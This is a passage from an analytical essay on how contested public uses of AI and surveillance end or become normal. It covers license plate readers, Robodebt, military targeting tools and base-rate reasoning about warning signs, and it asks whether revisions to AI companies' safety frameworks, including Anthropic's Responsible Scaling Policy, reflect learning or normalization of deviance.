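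Many cities had rejected one supplier of license plate readers but not the technology. Denver's council voted unanimously against renewing Flock's contract in 2025, but the mayor extended it anyway. In February 2026 he dropped Flock and proposed a competitor, Axon, whose contract the council approved 7–6 (Denver Gazette, *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon*, 2026). The new system has 50 cameras, down from 110, according to the ACLU of Colorado, and requests for data from outside agencies must go through the city attorney. These changes help people worried about immigration enforcement, but the city still records where innocent people drive. Schneier (2026), in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, doubted that switching brands made much difference. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* identified a handful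 of cities that had made the same switch. Florida's highway rule avoids this weakness because it applies to the technology, whichever company supplies it.

### Comparing the five

| | CIA program | Robodebt | Predictive policing | Armed robots | Flock cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims who could sue | Known, but American courts turned most away | Yes, and one won a court ruling | Few knew the police had listed them | None | Some wrongly stopped drivers |
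| Court or inquiry with access to records | Senate committee, after the program had ended | Federal Court, then Royal Commission | Police inspector general | Not needed, because the draft was public | State and city audits |
| Named official who authorized it | President and Justice Department lawyers | Ministers and senior officials | Police chiefs | Supervisors, in a recorded vote | Varies by town |
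| Cost of stopping | Low by 2009 | High | Low | Almost none | Low, apart from removal |
| First serious objection | Inside the government, in 2002 | Inside the government, before launch | Years after launch | Before any use | Mostly years after installation |
| Has the reversal held? | Yes, so far | Yes, though related practices continued | The software is gone, but similar methods remain | Yes, so far | In part, because some cities changed supplier |

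The most common feature, found in four cases, is that officials could stop without losing much. That was not true of the military once Project Maven had become entrenched. The exception is Robodebt, where the government had counted on the savings and stopped only when it was about to lose in court.

An early objection helped little when it stayed private. Government lawyers objected to Robodebt before it began, earlier than anyone objected to the other programs that went into use, but it still ran for more than four years. The objection to San Francisco's robots was public, and elected officials could act on it. Knowing who authorized a practice also helped little. The lawyers who approved the CIA's techniques became famous, but none of them faced charges.

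For all four programs that went into use, outsiders obtained records that the operators had not published. Journalists obtained the CIA records before any official inquiry reported. But British police kept using live facial recognition despite an outside evaluation and a defeat in court, and even though operations were easy to cancel. So none of the features in the table guarantees that a practice will end.

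These five cases were chosen because they ended, so they can suggest causes but can't prove them without a comparison to programs that continued. They are also famous, which may exaggerate the importance of journalists and courts, since programs that an agency quietly dropped because they didn't work would leave little trace. Flock's customers offer the best chance to test the causes, because thousands of agencies signed similar contracts with the company and more than 200 places have ended or suspended theirs. A researcher could match those places with similar towns that renewed, and check whether wrongful stops, audits or recorded votes had been more common in the first group.

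## Which early signs predict acceptance, and how well

A harmful use of AI is easiest to stop while few people depend on it, but at that point there is little evidence of harm. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early signs of acceptance would let people act before the harm was well documented. A sign is useful only if it appears more often in uses that last than in uses that end.

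### Nine signs and where to look for them

The cases so far suggest nine signs that a contested use is becoming an accepted practice. Each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | What to measure | Public data | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials renew a power without independent evaluation | Share of renewals for which an outsider finished an evaluation before the decision | Council minutes, legislative records, press releases | The trial was too small to justify the cost |
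| Approval moves to lower ranks | Lowest rank that may approve, with dates | Published or leaked directives | The decision is urgent, or junior staff know the case best |
| Each decision takes less time | Median time from proposal to approval | Rare; some audits and testimony | Better tools gather the evidence faster |
| Reviewers refuse almost nothing | Share of proposals refused | Almost none | Staff drop weak proposals earlier |
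| Officials count success by volume | Share of published results that count outputs, such as arrests | Press releases, budget requests | Outputs are the easiest thing to count |
| Categories of target widen | Share of uses that serve the original purpose | Deployment records, written policies | The first rule left out a serious danger |
| Officials adopt softer names | Dates on which documents change terms | Manuals, contracts, archived websites | The new term is more accurate |
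| Harm reports stop | Time since the last report was due | Agency websites, the Internet Archive | A legal duty to report ended |
| The agency retires older systems | Date on which staff lose the last alternative | Budgets, procurement notices | The old system was failing |

Time per decision and the refusal rate are the best measures of whether a review is real, but agencies almost never publish them. An outsider can calculate an upper limit on the average time. If ten reviewers each work eight hours and together approve 4,800 cases, they spent at most a minute per case on average.

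A refusal rate is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of how many proposals are wrong. The Israeli army's own sample suggested that about 10 percent of Lavender's names had no link to Hamas. If reviewers had refused 1 percent of the names, they would have missed about nine-tenths of the errors even if every refusal was correct. The same refusal rate would be reassuring if only 1 percent of the names were wrong.

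The other measures need strict definitions too. An evaluation should count only if someone outside the agency finished it before the decision. Otherwise the Metropolitan Police's own results would count as an evaluation of the Croydon cameras. A watchlist should count as wider only if it adds new kinds of people, even if it has doubled in size.

### The signs in uses that lasted and uses that ended

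| Sign | Uses that lasted | Uses that ended | In both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal without independent evaluation | Croydon's cameras | PredPol, which Los Angeles police used for about eight years before an outside review | Yes |
| Approval at lower ranks | American drone strikes, under the 2017 and 2025 rules | None found; San Francisco's draft policy on robots reserved approval for senior officers | No |
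| Less time per decision | Maven, with 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran | Robodebt, which sent as many notices in a week as staff had once investigated in a year | Yes |
| Almost no refusals | No figures | No figures | Unknown |
| Success counted by volume | London's arrest totals | Robodebt's forecast savings | Yes |
| Wider categories | London's watchlists; drone strikes on alleged drug boats | Flock's cameras, once federal border officers could search them | Yes |
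| Softer names | Maven's "points of interest" in Ukraine | The CIA's "enhanced interrogation"; Robodebt, officially the "Online Compliance Intervention" | Yes |
| Harm reports stop | American strikes in Somalia | None found; the CIA never published any | No |
| Older systems retired | Maven | None found | No |

Five signs appear both in uses that lasted and in uses that didn't, so they predict little by themselves. Three appear only in uses that lasted, but each has a weakness. The first is that lower-ranking officials are allowed to approve a use. Its absence shouldn't reassure an observer, because drone killings continued after Presidents Obama and Biden moved approval of strikes back up to senior officials. The second is that errors stop being published, but British police kept publishing their false alerts while the cameras spread. The third is that older systems are retired, which happened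 too late to give an early warning in the military's case, after Maven had been running for years.

Gaza had at least three of the signs: approval at lower ranks, shorter checks and a wider definition of a target. It fits neither column, because the mass strikes on junior militants stopped but outsiders don't know whether the army would use the same method again.

Some of these signs may even predict rejection. Wider access to Flock's cameras turned many towns against them, so a use that spreads visibly can provoke the opposition that ends it. Officials have most reason to rename a practice when people object to it, so a softer name may indicate controversy more than acceptance. PredPol, for example, closed two years after it changed its name.

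These cases are few, but larger collections exist. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated government systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had canceled, paused or banned. Thirty-one ended after they had gone into use, so a system can still be stopped after the trial stage. Nine ended after a pilot, three never got past development, and the other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on police facial recognition.

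The most common reason for ending or pausing a system, recorded in 31 cases, was that officials doubted it worked. Civil society groups had criticized or protested against 26 of the systems, and 19 had faced legal action. Doubts about effectiveness might predict an ending better than any of the nine signs predicts acceptance. But such doubts don't always lead to an ending, and police extended the British railway trial after its only alert was wrong. Redden and colleagues also collected only systems that had ended or been paused, so their list can't show how often officials had the same doubts and carried on.

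*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) built timelines for 40 contested algorithms, of which organizations had abandoned 24 and still used 16. One in Arkansas cut home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, and the state abandoned it three years later after a court ruled against it. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended on factors such as whether the public knew about the algorithm, how visible the criticism was and what regulators could do. They chose cases with plenty of public documents, so 24 out of 40 is not a general rate of abandonment. They also knew how each case had turned out when they looked for these factors, so the factors are still hypotheses.

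No published study appears to have recorded signs like these while uses of AI were still contested and then checked which uses lasted. Nobody can yet say how often any of the signs appears.

### What one sign can tell an observer

Invented numbers can show what such a study would need to find. Suppose police forces start 100 contested pilots and 30 become permanent. Some sign, such as renewal without evaluation, appears in 80 percent of the pilots that become permanent and 40 percent of the rest. That makes 24 permanent pilots with the sign and 28 others with it. The chance that a pilot with the sign will become permanent is

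24 ÷ (24 + 28) ≈ 46 percent

Seeing the sign raises the probability that a pilot becomes permanent from 30 percent to 46 percent, so the pilot is still slightly more likely to end. Not seeing the sign is more informative, because only six of the 48 pilots without it, or 12.5 percent, become permanent.

The result depends heavily on how often the sign appears in pilots that end, which is the figure that studies of survivors leave out.

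| Sign appears in pilots that last | Sign appears in pilots that end | Chance of lasting, once seen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 5% | 87% |

A second sign with the original rates of 80 and 40 percent would raise the 46 percent to 63 if the two signs occurred independently, but they probably don't. Commanders who want more targets, for example, may shorten the checks and also let junior officers approve strikes. If two signs always appear together, the second adds no information.

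How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. A campaigner who sought to ban every pilot with the sign would spend more than half their effort on pilots that would have ended anyway. Asking for an outside evaluation takes much less effort, and it would be reasonable to ask for one in all 52 cases.

Researchers on political violence have made this kind of comparison with real data. In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a report for a research group funded by the American government, Valentino (2016) examined all 32 mass killings that states began within their own borders from 1990 on. He recorded whether certain events happened in the 12 months before each killing began and in the 12 months before that. He did the same for ten randomly chosen country-years that had a high estimated risk of mass killing but did not come just before one.

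| Event | Year before a mass killing | One year earlier | High-risk comparison years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large protest, strike or riot | 53% | 34% | 40% |
| New national leader | 44% | 16% | 20% |
| First major attack on the government, or coup attempt | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Protests were the main trigger in a quarter of the mass killings, the same share as first attacks and coups. But large protests are a poor warning sign because they were also common in countries where no mass killing followed. First attacks and coup attempts were five times as common before a mass killing as in the comparison years, though this estimate is imprecise because there were only ten comparison years.

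Valentino took two precautions that a study of AI could copy. He counted every event that met his definition, even if it seemed unconnected to the later killing, because a forecaster can't know in advance which events will matter. He also worried that historians record small events mainly when something terrible follows, so he searched news reports from the time for protests. For AI, a researcher would have to log every change to a watchlist or a rule when it happened, instead of relying on the changes critics remembered afterward.

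### A warning system with a measured record

The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has published an assessment of the risk of mass killing every year since 2014. It defines a mass killing as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year by armed groups in the same country, whether government forces, rebels or militias, because the victims belong to a particular group. Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) describes the method:

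1. Researchers collect more than 30 variables for each country, going back to 1960. Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, the 2025–26 edition, lists them, including population, infant mortality, coup attempts in the past five years and government censorship.
2. A statistical model finds which combinations of these variables came before past killings. The method penalizes complexity, so the model discards variables that add little and is less likely to fit accidents of history.
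3. The researchers apply the model to the latest data and rank 168 countries by their chance of a new mass killing over two years.
4. To test the model, they build it on data from earlier years and compare its forecasts with what happened in later ones.

In these tests, about two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were among the 30 the model ranked highest that year. Thirty countries picked at random from the 168 would include only about 18 percent of those that had one.

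It still produces many false alarms because mass killing is rare. New mass killings begin in about 1.4 percent of countries, or roughly two, each year. In an average year, 28 or 29 of the 30 countries on the list won't have one. In the 2024–25 assessment, only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan had a risk above 10 percent over two years. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that India ranked fourth in the next assessment, with a risk of 7.5 percent.

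The list includes about 67 percent of the countries that have a new mass killing and about 17 percent of those that don't. That ratio is nearly four to one, compared with two to one for the invented sign. If a sign with the list's rates were applied to the 100 pilots, a flagged pilot would have about a 62 percent chance of becoming permanent, up from 30 percent for all pilots. The sign would be useful, but almost four in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

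The project also took years to reach this point. *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), an early account on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, noted that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan had all ranked high for risk before killings began there, but cautioned that the project's record was too short to evaluate.

The Early Warning Project warns that its variables are not causes. Countries that have not accepted a certain human rights protocol are at higher risk, but persuading them to accept it would not necessarily save anyone. The same caution applies to the nine signs. Banning euphemisms would not make a targeting system safer, and an agency that knew which signs outsiders were watching could avoid them without changing anything else.

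The Early Warning Project had more than 60 years of records to draw on, from peaceful countries as well as violent ones. To build something comparable for AI, researchers would need a dated list of contested uses, including those that agencies quietly dropped, and an agreed definition of when a use had become permanent. Nobody has published such a list.

### Learning or normalization?

The best dated records of changing AI standards come from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Many of these developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards they will apply to more capable models, and revise them from time to time. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, ask whether such companies are drifting as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. They argue that a company can complete every safety process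 and still drift toward failure, because the drift happens through those processes. They identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure. Competition makes safety checks look like an obstacle, until the people urging caution have to prove that something is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success. People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy. This is Vaughan's term for the way warnings weaken as they move up a hierarchy.
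- Erosion of independent oversight. Regulators gradually come to work with an industry more than they check it.

Each mechanism appears in at least one of three disasters. Barkett and colleagues use the Challenger disaster, which Vaughan studied, to illustrate production pressure and false assurance.

Structural secrecy is clearest in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which began when a relief valve stuck open. Operators had long handled minor faults with informal workarounds, without reporting them systematically, because treating every fault as a crisis would have been unworkable. On the day of the accident, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor.

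The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of eroding oversight. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had updated an old model instead of designing a new one, partly to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. During development, engineers gave the software more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled some of the agency's engineers.

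The comparison with AI is strongest on oversight, because AI developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, much as Boeing did. It is weaker on production pressure. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has reversed as it did at NASA, but their evidence is mostly theoretical work on AI races rather than records of particular decisions.

The paper acknowledges that it chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and that such documentation exists only after a failure. The cases can therefore show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies and the companies have rewritten their policies, but these events could reflect either normalization or an organization learning under difficult conditions.

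Barkett and colleagues propose, but have not carried out, a partial test of whether a company is learning or normalizing. If it is learning, its rule changes should follow new safety evidence, and its thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing, the changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

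### Coding a policy's revision history

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of published safety frameworks and recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated one. In their own accounts, companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

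The 75 percent share of weakenings leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48 percent. Zhu used language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, for the first round of coding and the reliability checks. No other person coded the changes independently. Zhu recorded the direction of each change but not what prompted it.

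The full test would add four steps to Zhu's. A researcher would:

1. record the reason the company gave for each change;
2. ask someone who has not read the policies to compile dated lists of safety events, such as incidents and test results, and of competitive events, such as rivals' releases and large contracts;
3. note which events happened in a fixed period before each change, for example 90 days;
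4. compare the result with what chance would produce.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good example because it has gone through nine versions since September 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists the revisions on a public web page, and the change log in version 3.4 gives more detail. The table shows one change from each of six revisions. The codes in the last column are provisional because they rely on the company's own reasons for the changes.

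| Version | Change | Direction | Company's reason | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longest gap between full tests rises from three months to six | Weaker | Frequent tests had left too little time for better ones | Learning |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs | Stronger | To clarify which capabilities need more safeguards | Unclear |
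| 2.2, May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker | The threats in question depend little on insiders stealing a model | Learning, if the analysis was new |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops a pledge to pause development if safety falls behind | Weaker | Lessons from more than two years of use | Disputed |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company may request outside reviews | Stronger | None given | Unclear |
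| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weaker | Some information is highly sensitive, and the company is growing | Neither |

Even the first row is debatable. Anthropic missed the three-month deadline by three days before it doubled the interval. The company said the delay had allowed better tests, which is a sensible lesson from experience. A skeptic could answer that it loosened a rule soon after breaking it. The fact that the rule became looser doesn't settle the question, because good evidence sometimes justifies loosening a rule.

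Version 3.0 is the hardest to code. Anthropic's (2026) announcement attributed the rewrite to experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who openly gave TIME a competitive reason, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

An Anthropic insider gave a more innocent explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If so, the company used an exception it had announced in advance rather than drifting. But the exception tied the safety standard to what competitors did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored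 12 companies' policies before the rewrite, had already criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for such clauses.

The current policy goes further in that direction. An appendix commits Anthropic to delay development if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but does not firmly promise to. Barkett and colleagues would expect such clauses under normalization. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments the company would not keep, and it welcomed the new public risk reports. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

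A researcher who matched these revisions with competitive events would soon run into the base-rate problem again. Suppose rivals release important models at random, on average once a month. The chance that at least one release falls in any given 90-day period is

1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95 percent

Almost every revision would come after a competitive event, even if the event did not cause it, so the researcher would have to ask whether weakening revisions follow such events more often than strengthening ones do. One company's eight revisions are too few to answer that, but Zhu found 19 across seven developers, and the number is growing.

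A search for events before a rule change can also miss events that the company expects. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its narrowed security standard, eight days after version 2.2 made that change. A search of the 90 days before the revision would miss the launch, although the company must have been preparing for it. The coming launch may have hurried staff into loosening the rule, or it may have led them to examine the threats properly for the first time. Drafts and meeting records could show which, but outsiders saw such records from NASA and Boeing only because investigators obtained them after people had died.
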